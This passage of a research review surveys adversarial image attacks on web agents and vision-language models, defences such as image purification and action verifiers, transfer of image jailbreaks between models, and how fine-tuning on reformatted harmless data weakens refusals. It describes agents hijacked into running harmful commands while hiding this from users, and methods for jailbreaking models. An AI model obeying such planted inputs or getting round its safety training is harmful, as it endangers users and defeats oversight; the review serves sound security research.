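| All | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

More than half of the real effects came from one model, Qwen3.5-4B. Liu and colleagues measured the first column offline and the other two in live use, where web rendering, cropping and compression could disturb the patch. Some agents wrote malformed commands, clicked in the wrong place or returned to the user's task. In some successful attacks, the agent ran the harmful command and then resumed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything.

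The Oxford success rates are most comparable to the first column, because they count exact text. The loss at the later stages might be smaller in the Oxford set-up, where the target text was already in the format the agent's software executes. But Aichberger and colleagues placed the patches directly on screenshots, so their rates don't account for what a website does to an uploaded image.

Liu and colleagues also moved a patch to eight nearby positions. The patch had made the model write the command in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position, but it failed in all 96 attempts at the new ones. They had trained it at only one position, whereas Seip and Hein trained on every position in the product grid, so an attacker can overcome this weakness at least in a regular layout.

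Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, explain another reason why attacks fail in practice. Many web agents choose an item by its label, for example "click 3". If the page reloads with the items in a different order, an attack that always produces "click 3" may select the wrong item. Their attack uses the correct label for each version of the page. It also optimizes only the part of the output that the agent's software turns into an action, and this change alone raised average success from 70.4% to 91.9%.

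The 91.9% is an average over four agent set-ups and 2,250 tasks, with a budget of 16/255. The strongest earlier attack they tested reached 17.4% when they judged it by the action the browser executed. They didn't test the Oxford patches. They also had to adapt the earlier attacks to their task, which may have put those attacks at a disadvantage. Success meant getting the agent to click the attacker's item in a list of plausible choices, which is probably easier than making it run an unrelated terminal command.

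Simple attacks can make a model look safer than it is. In *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) tested three gradient-based attacks on shopping agents. The attacks succeeded 52.6% to 66.9% of the time on LLaVA-v1.5 but only 6.5% to 15.5% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL. Seip and Hein's attack reached a success rate of more than 80% on Qwen3-VL, a later model in the same family. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that Qwen2.5-VL might also do much worse against a stronger attack.

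None of these studies retested the original Oxford patches, so those exact success rates still come from one set of experiments. None reports an attack on real users either. Seip and Hein used a mock shop, Liu and colleagues used pages they controlled, and Han and colleagues swapped images inside their own browser.

### Cleaning the image

Aichberger and colleagues suggested several defences but tested none. One was to crop, blur or recompress the screenshot to disrupt the perturbation. They warned that this could also make the agent less accurate. Later studies have measured how such changes affect both the attack and the agent's accuracy.

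*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that JPEG compression cut the success rate of Seip and Hein's attack on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. The rate rose to 53.3% when the attacker accounted for the compression. Arnab and colleagues had found the same weakness in JPEG defences for segmentation models in 2017. Han and colleagues' attack still succeeded 75.2% of the time after compression, which also made the agent fail 10.7% of the normal tasks it had previously completed. Strong random noise reduced that attack's success rate to 45.7% but made the agent fail 41.5% of those tasks.

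Lin and colleagues tested a more elaborate method, which adds noise to the screenshot and then removes it with a diffusion model. Their attacks could make visible changes to the image, with a budget of 64/255, and had to survive typical web processing. The method lowered the agent's accuracy on normal pages by 3 percentage points. On attacked pages, the agent still chose the right product 85.0% of the time, compared with at most 40.0% for simpler filters that lowered accuracy on normal pages by no more than 3 points. These results are for an attacker who doesn't know that the screenshot is being cleaned.

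The method has to work at the screenshot's full resolution. Scores on questions about text in photographs fell by 35.7 points when images were shrunk to the diffusion model's usual size, compared with 4.0 points at full size. Seip and Hein had dismissed this kind of defence as too slow for agents. The faster version takes about one second per cleaned copy of a shop page and uses four copies for each decision, so it would noticeably slow an agent down.

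Detecting the altered image is also difficult. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that some detectors for web agents recognise explicit instructions or visible perturbations but largely fail on imperceptible ones. Changing the agent's instructions hardly helps either. Seip and Hein tried a safety prompt that ranks trusted instructions above other content and, separately, a prompt asking the model to reconsider its choice, but their attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time on every model.

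### Checking the action

Aichberger and colleagues also proposed a verifier, a separate component that compares the agent's next action with the user's request. It never processes the screen, so a malicious image can't mislead it directly.

Google has built something very similar for the agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model that can veto any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. It receives only a summary of the proposed action, with no unfiltered web content. Google designed it to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. It should also help against altered images, since the veto doesn't depend on how the attacker misled the main model. A harmful command unrelated to the user's goal would be fairly easy to catch.

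A seller's altered product photo is harder to catch, because buying a product is what the user asked for. Han and colleagues tested their attack against WebGuard, a defence that assesses the risk of each action before the agent takes it, and the attack's success rate stayed at 91.9%. Chrome's agent is also supposed to ask the user before completing a purchase, but a user who hasn't seen the alternatives may approve a poor choice.

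Chrome also limits which websites the agent can act on during a task. The full design hides content from unrelated sites, such as advertisements, but the first version did not. Even the full design would let through an altered photo on the site the user wants to visit.

Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In February 2026, attackers given 200 attempts against an agent using a graphical interface succeeded at least once 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards, according to the news site VentureBeat. In a different test in May, attempts against a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. No attack succeeded against the later Claude Opus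 5 in 129 browser scenarios, as The Decoder, another news site, reported from the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls the model the company's most robust so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

These results show progress against planted instructions, but they are weak evidence of resistance to altered images. Anthropic says the attacker in its browser tests tries and combines known prompt-injection techniques, which is different from computing a perturbation from the model's gradients. Outsiders can't run that white-box test on Claude because its weights aren't public.

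## Do image attacks work on models they were not built for?

Claude, GPT and Gemini have private weights, so an attacker who wants to fool one with an altered image has to build the image on an open model and hope it transfers. Such images often transfer between image classifiers but have mostly failed to transfer between vision-language models. The attacker's goal matters a lot, though, because making another model misdescribe a picture seems much easier than making it write an exact command or help with a harmful request.

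### Transfer between classifiers

Researchers have known for more than a decade that a perturbation built on one classifier often fools others, but how often depends heavily on the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred attack methods under the same conditions. They computed perturbations for 1,000 photographs on ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, and tried them on other networks. The table shows how often seven undefended networks gave a wrong label, in percent.

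| Network under attack | Basic iterative attack | With momentum | Strongest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 98.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6 | 53.4 | 98.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 98.7 |
| Swin | 15.7 | 28.1 | 96.3 |
| Visformer | 14.4 | 26.2 | 97.1 |
| PiT | 11.7 | 22.5 | 95.3 |
| ViT | 7.5 | 14.5 | 90.6 |

The basic attack is essentially PGD. It fooled ResNet-50, the network it was computed on, 99.6% of the time, but transferred poorly to other networks. Adding momentum carries over part of each earlier step, which makes the search less erratic. The strongest method also collects gradients over many transformed and slightly perturbed versions of the image. All three columns use the same budget and networks and differ only in the attack method, so poor transfer under plain PGD is weak evidence that transfer is impossible. Most of the early evidence on vision-language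 models comes from attacks similar to plain PGD.

These are untargeted attacks. When the strongest method had to produce one chosen label, its success rate on the same seven networks fell to between 13.0% and 34.3%. Another method did better, at 41.5% to 93.6%. Forcing a vision-language model to write a chosen text is also a targeted attack, and usually a harder one, because a sentence can go wrong in far more ways than a label.

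### The group's own attacks

The Oxford group's cross-prompt images, which keep working when the user changes the question, rarely work on a different model. Luo and colleagues found success rates near zero between models with clearly different designs, and around 10% overall between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which are related but use different language models. The perturbation limit was 16/255, and only the exact target text counted as success. The test was severe because the prompts and the model were both new. Mittal and colleagues confirmed in their reproduction that transfer between models is limited, which they attribute to the attack learning from a single model's feedback.

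The malicious patch that Aichberger and colleagues trained on three Llama models also failed on a fourth. Again, an attack counted as successful only if the model produced an exact text.

Neither attack was designed mainly to transfer between models, so these failures don't show how well a purpose-built attack would transfer. Members of the group had also tested attacks developed elsewhere. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024), Chen, Han and colleagues, including Gu and Torr, used harmful questions from existing collections, including AdvBench and SafeBench, to try jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-4V and on open models such as MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5, Fuyu, Qwen and CogVLM. They found that visual jailbreaks transferred less well than textual ones. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues cite the study as independent confirmation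 that two earlier image attacks transfer poorly, then report a much larger test of their own.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked and tested more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 they built for the purpose. Most came from Prismatic, a collection of models assembled from interchangeable image encoders and language models, so the team could vary one component at a time.

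They wanted harmful help, not a fixed phrase. For each of many harmful prompts they had an example of a helpful answer, and they looked for one image that made all those answers likely:

min over the image of − Σₙ Σₘ log pₘ( answerₙ | promptₙ, image )

Here n indexes the prompts and m the models under attack. The attacker could use any 512 by 512 pixel image, even one that didn't resemble an ordinary photograph. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and useful the answers to new prompts were.

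The team built attack images against 30 different models. The images always jailbroke the model they were built for, but none transferred to any other model. This was true even when two models shared an image encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The team also built three images against groups of eight models at once, and each jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it. Surprisingly, jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

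In the team's tests, attacks transferred only between models that were nearly copies of each other. In one test, the models started from identical components and differed only in some extra training data. An image built to attack one model raised the judge's score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built for. In another test, the team attacked a model after one pass through its training data and then tried the image on later versions of the same model. By the third pass, the score had fallen to about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% that the model scored without an attack.

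Combining near-copies of the target model worked much better, and an image built on eight of them scored close to the maximum. The exception was a model that had the same encoder and language model as the others, but that its developers had trained in two stages, first adjusting only the adapter that connects the two parts. No image transferred to it, even from the eight near-copies. This suggests that the way a model feeds pictures into its language model matters a lot for transfer.

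The team also suggests that images give an attacker too much freedom. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allows about 10¹⁰⁴ possibilities, while a colour image of this size allows roughly 10 to the power of 1.9 million. Among so many images, some will jailbreak any given model, or any set of eight models, by exploiting quirks that no other model has. If this is right, restricting the image should improve transfer, and later work made it possible to check this.

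Niu and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported that jailbreak images built on three versions of MiniGPT-4 transferred to four other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this, partly because Niu's team counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success and didn't report how often the models complied without the attack. When Schaeffer's team gave the same model one of the published example prompts without an image, they got almost the same answer.

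Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable attacks are impossible, and they say limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated ones. Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, also found that their jailbreak images didn't transfer between models. They studied Meta's Chameleon family, which processes image and text together from the start instead of connecting them through an adapter.

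### Why text might transfer when images do not

Text jailbreaks, by contrast, have worked on models they were not built for. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to compute strings of text that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard, although other researchers have since questioned how universal such strings are. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that text and image attacks differ because attacks on the input that models share can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal representation can't unless the two models' representations line up.

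They start with a simple mathematical case. Take a network that turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and computes a score from them with weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network can store the same information differently. Its internal numbers are Q⁻¹φ(x) instead of φ(x), and its weights are Qᵀw instead of w, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same score for every input, and an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

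If the attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the internal numbers, the first network's score changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which can be completely different. For example, suppose each network has two internal numbers, and the first network computes its score from the first number while the second network computes the same score from the second. An attack that raises only the first number then changes only the first network's score.

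If Q is a random rotation, the attack is as likely to push the second network's score away from the attacker's goal as toward it. The typical effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first, where H is the number of internal numbers. For H = 4,096, that is 1.2%.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the team also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that were identical except for their random starting points, and looked for perturbations that would make the classifiers mistake pictures of one class for another. Pixel perturbations transferred with little loss, but perturbations of the networks' internal layers mostly didn't transfer. Some at the first layer did, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 in the maximum norm. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is common,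 even the smallest budget was about four times the usual 16/255, so the pixel results are weak evidence about whether inconspicuous changes transfer.

With language models, Gupta and colleagues compared typed text with "soft prompts", lists of numbers fed to the model in place of words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model rarely worked on an independently developed model, but they did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model that the team had further trained on different data. The internal representations of those versions were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. The soft-prompt attacks were erratic even on the models they were built for, which weakens this evidence.

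The last experiments used the Prismatic models, on which image jailbreaks had failed. The team computed a text jailbreak on two models at a time and tried it, without any image, on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and was higher on models that shared a language model with the two used to compute the jailbreak. The team then bypassed the adapter by directly altering the numbers it passes to the language model, and these attacks did transfer. Just after the adapter, the representations of pictures differed between every pair of models, but by the last layer they were similar again in models with the same language model. So the adapter seems to be what stops image jailbreaks from transferring, which fits the earlier finding that images built on other models never worked on the two-stage model.

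Every vision-language model can take the same image file as input, so by the definition in the mathematical case, changing the image's pixels is an attack on the input and ought to transfer. Gupta and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating text as the model's real input and a picture as something closer to a disturbance of its internal activity. They compare the picture to an implant in a human brain. The adapter experiments give this view some support, but it makes the rule less useful for prediction, because someone has to decide case by case which kind of attack an image is. The experiments on vision-language models also covered only those with adapters. For Chameleon, the team can only suggest that the internal representations of images differ too.

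### A jailbreak image that does transfer

The most direct challenge comes from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026). Its attack, UltraBreak, uses one open model, Qwen2-VL, to build a single image meant to make any model comply with any harmful request.

UltraBreak restricts the image, in line with the earlier argument about freedom. The image has to keep working when the program shifts, rotates and resizes it, and the loss penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The loss also rewards answers with roughly the right meaning, whereas earlier attacks required exact words. No budget limits how much the attack can change the image, and the result is a visibly artificial pattern with shapes resembling letters. The attacker also controls the text and wraps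 each request in a fixed template.

Because of the template, a fair test has to separate the effects of the text and the image. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests for which each of four models not used to build the image gave harmful help, as rated by a judge model.

| Model | No attack | Template only | Template and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
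| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |

On LLaVA-1.6, nearly all of the attack's success comes from the template rather than the image. On the other three models, the template alone succeeds about 4% of the time on average, and adding the image raises that to 46%, so the image attack does transfer to them. Two of the three are earlier or later Qwen models, though Cui and colleagues point out that they come from separate training pipelines. The third, GLM-4.1V, comes from a different company.

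Removing the restrictions on the image cut average success on the four models from 57.6% to 29.9%, even with the template and the more flexible loss. This supports the idea that unrestricted images overfit to one model. The answers weren't always very useful, however. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, the average was 0.55 for Qwen-VL-Chat but only 0.19 for GLM-4.1V.

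The evidence on commercial models is weaker. UltraBreak's average success on GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku was 32.26%, compared with 20.00% for the same requests with no attack. These are small, cheap models, and the team left out the most harmful requests. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 50 requests, so the gain on each model would be five to seven answers. The team also reported no results for the template alone on these models, so the image may account for only part of the gain.

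UltraBreak also may not be the same kind of attack as a faint perturbation. Developers train vision-language models to read text in pictures, and Cui and colleagues think UltraBreak's letter-like shapes work because many models respond to them in similar ways. An older method, FigStep, needs no gradients and writes part of the harmful request in the picture. On SafeBench, it succeeded 66.5% of the time on average across the models UltraBreak wasn't built on, compared with 71.1% for UltraBreak. Unlike UltraBreak, which reuses one picture, FigStep needs a new one for every request. Still, both results suggest that attacks transfer most easily when they use something models have learned to read.

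### Changing what the model sees

Attacks with a more modest aim have done much better on commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered pictures can make GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini misinterpret them in a way the attacker chose.

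These attacks change what the model recognizes in an image. Cui and colleagues likewise separate Li's study and similar ones from jailbreaks, describing them as work on imperceptible perturbations that steer image recognition. The success rates therefore don't contradict the failed jailbreak transfers reported by Schaeffer's team. A model that mistakes a dog for a cat will still refuse a harmful request. Earlier studies show the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues list four in their survey that report clear transfer. Two included misclassification, one included a target output, and the fourth is the disputed work by Niu's team.

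A likely reason is that models trained on similar pictures must learn roughly the same thing about what a dog looks like, so an image that moves one encoder's output towards "dog" tends to move another's the same way. Nothing in training makes the same pattern of pixels bypass safety training in different language models. This would also explain why pixel attacks on recognition transfer, even though Gupta and colleagues group image attacks with disturbances to a model's internals. Transfer may depend on whether two models treat the relevant feature alike, regardless of where the attack enters.

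Changing how a model interprets an image can still do harm. An agent that picks products from their photographs might pick the wrong one, and a moderation system might let a dangerous picture through.

The methods that help here resemble those that help with classifiers. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked models that match pictures with captions by altering the picture and replacing words in the caption. Their early attempts with more elaborate loss functions mostly raised success on the model under attack and helped little or not at all on others. A simpler attack transferred better, beating the strongest earlier method by 8% to 15% on one dataset. They attribute good transfer to "flat" solutions, perturbations that work almost as well when changed slightly. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for classifiers, and Cui's team found that their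 more flexible loss gave a smoother landscape to search.

### Close relatives and strangers

The web-agent attack of Han and colleagues makes an agent click on the attacker's item. It falls between attacks on recognition and attacks that force exact commands. Its perturbation budget is 16/255, so its change to an ordinary picture is inconspicuous, unlike UltraBreak's.

Perturbations built on Phi-3 Vision succeeded 88.3% of the time on its successor, Phi-3.5 Vision, but only 15% of the time on LLaVA-1.6 and 4.5% on LLaVA-1.5. Success rates ranged from 81.2% to 93.5% between models of the same lineage, such as a model and a later version or further-trained variant, and from 4.5% to 23.8% between different families.

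The high figures matter for companies that take an open model, train it further and keep the new weights private. An attacker can build an image using the public model, and it will often work on the private one. Being in the same family isn't always enough, since Oxford's malicious patches failed on a fourth Llama model. But that attack had to make the model produce dozens of exact tokens, while the click depends on only a few.

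Han and colleagues also measured how much the perturbation changed the loss on the attacker's command. On all four pairs of models from different families, it reduced the loss by between 31.6% and 70.0%, making the command more likely, even though the agent usually clicked elsewhere. If the models' representations were related by a random rotation, as in the mathematical case above, the perturbation would make the command less likely about half the time, and all four pairs would show a reduction by chance only once in 16 tries. Four pairs are a small sample, and each source model was used for two of them, but the result suggests that the perturbations transfer, though usually too weakly to change the agent's decision. A stronger method might change it.

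### What would settle the question?

The Oxford group has funding to find out whether attacks transfer poorly because the techniques are weak or for a more fundamental reason. The evidence so far points to weak techniques for attacks on recognition, which already work on commercial models, and for jailbreaks that use conspicuous images against small open models. Neither explanation has strong support yet for attacks in which an inconspicuous image makes an unrelated model run an exact command or give harmful help.

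One clear success would settle whether these attacks transfer. Someone would have to build an image using only open models, within a perturbation limit such as 16/255, and use it to make an unrelated commercial model carry out a specified harmful action. To show that the perturbation was responsible, they would also need to test the same request with the unaltered image and with no image.

More failures would prove much less, because a better attack might still succeed. Transfer between classifiers also looked weak with plain PGD until researchers improved on it. To argue that the obstacle is fundamental, the group would need to identify it and show that removing it restores transfer. They could start with the Prismatic models. The two-stage model, which resisted every image built on other models, has the same encoder and language model as its relatives, so the main difference is how its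 developers trained the adapter. Researchers could try the best transfer methods from classifiers, along with the restrictions that UltraBreak uses, between the two-stage model and one of its relatives. If one of these methods works, the earlier attacks failed because of their technique. If they all fail, but succeed after further training aligns the two adapters, the explanation of Gupta and colleagues would look much stronger.

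The group is also exploring attacks through sound. The University of Oxford quotes Bibi on the possibility that an inaudible sound might make a phone's assistant send messages. In language models that receive sound through a separate encoder and adapter, these attacks could show whether the difficulty of transferring attacks between models is specific to images.

Even if there is a real obstacle to transfer now, it might not last as models grow. Some researchers think that larger models have more similar internal representations, and Gupta and colleagues note that this could eventually let attacks on representations transfer widely. There is little evidence on how size affects transfer, and it is mixed. Building the UltraBreak image on a larger model improved transfer, but the attack transferred worse when the target was larger. The largest target in that comparison had 32 billion parameters.

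## Does fine-tuning on harmless tasks undo safety training?

The attacks described so far change a model's input, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. It continues training on a smaller dataset, usually to make the model better at one job, such as answering a company's customers or solving maths problems. Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights. For some closed models, customers upload their data and the provider runs the training, so the weights stay private.

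Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The Oxford group tested whether this also happens with data that have definite right answers, and found that it didn't unless someone deliberately reformatted the data. Other researchers have seen refusals weaken by accident, mostly with more aggressive training.

### The first warning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

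After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for LLaMA-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Dolly raised the share slightly less, to 12.1% for LLaMA-2 and 23.9% for GPT-3.5.

The training objective helps explain how this can happen. Fine-tuning looks for weights θ that make the answers in the dataset likely:

min over θ of − Σᵢ log p_θ( answerᵢ | requestᵢ )

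Nothing in this sum rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, so refusals can weaken without penalty. Qi and colleagues tried to prevent this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the Alpaca dataset by adding safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. Adding 250 examples cut the share of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. The share before fine-tuning was 5.5%.

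### Tasks with right answers

Alpaca and Dolly are open-ended, but many companies fine-tune on narrower tasks where they can check the answers. Eiras, Petrov, Torr, Kumar and Bibi studied this case in *Do as I Do (Safely)* (2024). An earlier workshop version was titled *Mimicking User Data*.

The team used seven standard datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), and HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA and WinoGrande (sentence completion). Most experiments used LLaMA-2 7B. They tested each fine-tuned model on two sets of harmful requests, Harmful Instructions and Harmful Questions, and used a judge model to classify each answer as harmful or not. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0% on the instructions and 19% on the questions.

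With the datasets in their usual format, fine-tuning did not measurably weaken safety. Success stayed at 0% on the instructions for every dataset and fell slightly on the questions, to between 14% and 18%. The models also learned their tasks, with accuracy rising from 19% to 30% on GSM8K and from 27% to 94% on HellaSwag. Eiras and colleagues concluded that ordinary users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

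A malicious user can get a very different result from the same data. Eiras and colleagues rewrote the datasets in three ways that made them look like instructions, without adding harmful content. The table shows the highest success rate, in percent, among the three for each set of requests.

| Dataset | Questions, usual format | Instructions, reformatted | Questions, reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|
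| BoolQ, answer only | 17 | 20 | 56 |
| BoolQ, with explanation | 17 | 23 | 49 |
| GSM8K | 17 | 45 | 59 |
| HellaSwag | 18 | 84 | 81 |
| MMLU | 16 | 52 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 15 | 34 | 54 |
| PIQA | 14 | 80 | 79 |
| WinoGrande | 15 | 63 | 74 |

These are worst cases, and the effect of each format was hard to predict. On HellaSwag, the success rate on the instructions ranged from 0.6% to 84% depending on the format, and no format was the most harmful on every dataset. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't control the outcome precisely. For two of the formats, they also trained on only a small random sample of the data, so the amount of training changed along with the format.

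GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on PIQA alone through OpenAI's service. It complied with about 0.2% of harmful instructions in the usual format and 28% to 56% after reformatting. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that screening fine-tuning data example by example is a limited defence, because filters and safety judges struggle to spot harmless-looking data that weakens refusals.

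### Teaching refusals in the user's own format

Eiras and colleagues suspected that ordinary safety examples work poorly here because they look nothing like the user's data. A model could learn to refuse plainly worded requests and still comply when a request resembles the task it has just learned. Their remedy, which they call Paraphrase, has four steps:

1. The provider starts with a standard set of safety examples.
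2. It takes a few samples from the user's data.
3. A second language model rewrites each safety example in the format and style of those samples, but keeps the refusal as the answer.
4. The provider mixes the rewritten examples into the user's data and fine-tunes as usual.

The training objective then has a second part:

min over θ of − Σᵢ log p_θ( answerᵢ | taskᵢ ) − Σⱼ log p_θ( refusalⱼ | rewritten requestⱼ )

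The format is now the same in both parts, so the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless tasks by their content.

The team compared Paraphrase with two simpler methods. One adds the safety examples unchanged, and the other adds only the 100 longest. The table shows the worst success rate, in percent, on the harmful instructions for LLaMA-2 7B.

| Dataset | No safety data | Unchanged examples | 100 longest | Paraphrase |
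|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.4 | 63.5 | 68.5 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | 51.9 | 13.1 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| PIQA | 79.8 | 77.1 | 72.9 | 0.2 |

Eiras and colleagues summarise this as less than 1% for their method against 5% to 84% for the baselines. The 84% comes from adding no safety data. With the two simpler methods, the worst cases still ranged from 5.6% to 77.1%. On the harmful questions, Paraphrase reduced success on reformatted data to between 3% and 10%.

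For honest users, however, unchanged safety examples worked better than Paraphrase. With data in the usual format, they lowered success on the harmful questions to between 0% and 3%, compared with 9% to 19% for Paraphrase. A provider worried only about accidents might therefore prefer the simpler method.

Paraphrase reduced accuracy only slightly for honest users, by 0.6 percentage points on PIQA, 1.7 on HellaSwag and 1.9 on MMLU. Models fine-tuned with it refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "shoot a photo", than models fine-tuned with the other methods. They still refused fewer than the original LLaMA-2, which refused 78% of them.

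For a provider, the main drawback is that every customer's data may need its own rewritten safety set, though a small one may be enough. On PIQA, when rewritten safety examples made up 1% of the data, success fell below 5% in most cases. Under one of the formats, the simpler methods never got it below 40%, even when safety examples made up 50% of the data. PIQA has 16,113 training examples, so 1% means about 160 rewrites, which is far less work than repeating the original safety training for each customer.

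Eiras and colleagues point out that a user could also attack the rewriting step, using data designed to make the second model write bad safety examples, or even harmful answers in place of refusals. They left this for future work, so their results cover only attackers who don't know about the defence. Several of the image defences described earlier looked strong against such attackers but failed once attackers took them into account.

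### When maths lessons did weaken refusals

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on 100 random GSM8K problems, and the share of harmful instructions it followed rose from 0% to 41%. Eiras and colleagues had measured 0% after fine-tuning on all 7,473 GSM8K training problems.

He and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why harmless data can do this. Suppose the model takes one training step on a harmless example z. The loss on a harmful answer z′ then falls by approximately

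η · ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

where ℓ is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more likely. For GSM8K, the average similarity with harmful examples was slightly positive, at 0.01, while for random Alpaca examples it was about −0.04. These values are tiny, and He and colleagues present the idea as a conjecture. But choosing data this way did make a difference. The 100 maths problems least similar to harmful examples raised success to only 19%, although they also improved maths accuracy less, by 0.8 points compared with 2.6 for a random choice.

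In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also trained LLaMA-2 7B on GSM8K. The table compares the three studies, with rates in percent. The first three rows all use harmful instructions from AdvBench, but each team used a different judge model.

| Study | Training on GSM8K | Harmful requests | Success before | Success after | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
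| Eiras and colleagues | Full set, one pass | AdvBench | 0 | 0 | 19 → 30 |
| He and colleagues | 100 problems, five passes | AdvBench | 0 | 41 | 18 → 21 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Six passes | AdvBench | 0.2 | 0.3 | 20 → 33 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Six passes | DirectHarm4 | 2.8 | 11 | 20 → 33 |

The training methods differed a lot. Eiras and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. He and colleagues changed all the weights, with a learning rate two and a half times as high. Their model lost many of its refusals and gained less than three points in maths. The result varied widely between their five runs, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points.

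The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Lyu and colleagues used an even higher one and saw almost no change on AdvBench. They did find that safety worsened on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests they built from the kinds that fine-tuned models answer most readily. The prompt template, the fixed text wrapped around each request, mattered even more. Under one common template, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 rose from 5% to 46%.

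This weakens the conclusion that ordinary users are safe. A 0% rate on AdvBench doesn't rule out damage that a harder test would find. The Harmful Questions results are somewhat reassuring, because LLaMA-2 failed 19% of them before fine-tuning and did no worse afterward. But Eiras and colleagues tested only one usual format per dataset.

### Is careless training to blame?

Eiras and colleagues contrast their 0% with the 16.1% and 12.1% that Qi and colleagues measured after training on Alpaca and Dolly, and they attribute the difference to the type of data. They describe the conditions as the same, but Qi and colleagues changed all the model's weights and used their own 330 requests and a different judge. Some of the difference may therefore come from the training method.

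*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) suggests that fine-tuning on harmless tasks does undo safety training, but argues that poor training settings cause much of the damage. Torr and Bibi co-wrote this later paper, so it isn't an independent check. The team fine-tuned several models on Dolly and tested them on AdvBench. Switching to LoRA lowered the attack success rate on LLaMA-2 from 16.0% to 3.7%. Adjusting the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples behind each update) and similar settings lowered it to 4.6%.

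They also proposed keeping a running average of the weights during training, starting from the original model, which prevents sudden moves away from it. The table shows success rates on AdvBench after training on Dolly, in percent.

| Training method | LLaMA-2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Phi-3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.0 | 63.5 | 49.0 |
| Adjusted settings | 4.6 | 13.3 | 18.3 |
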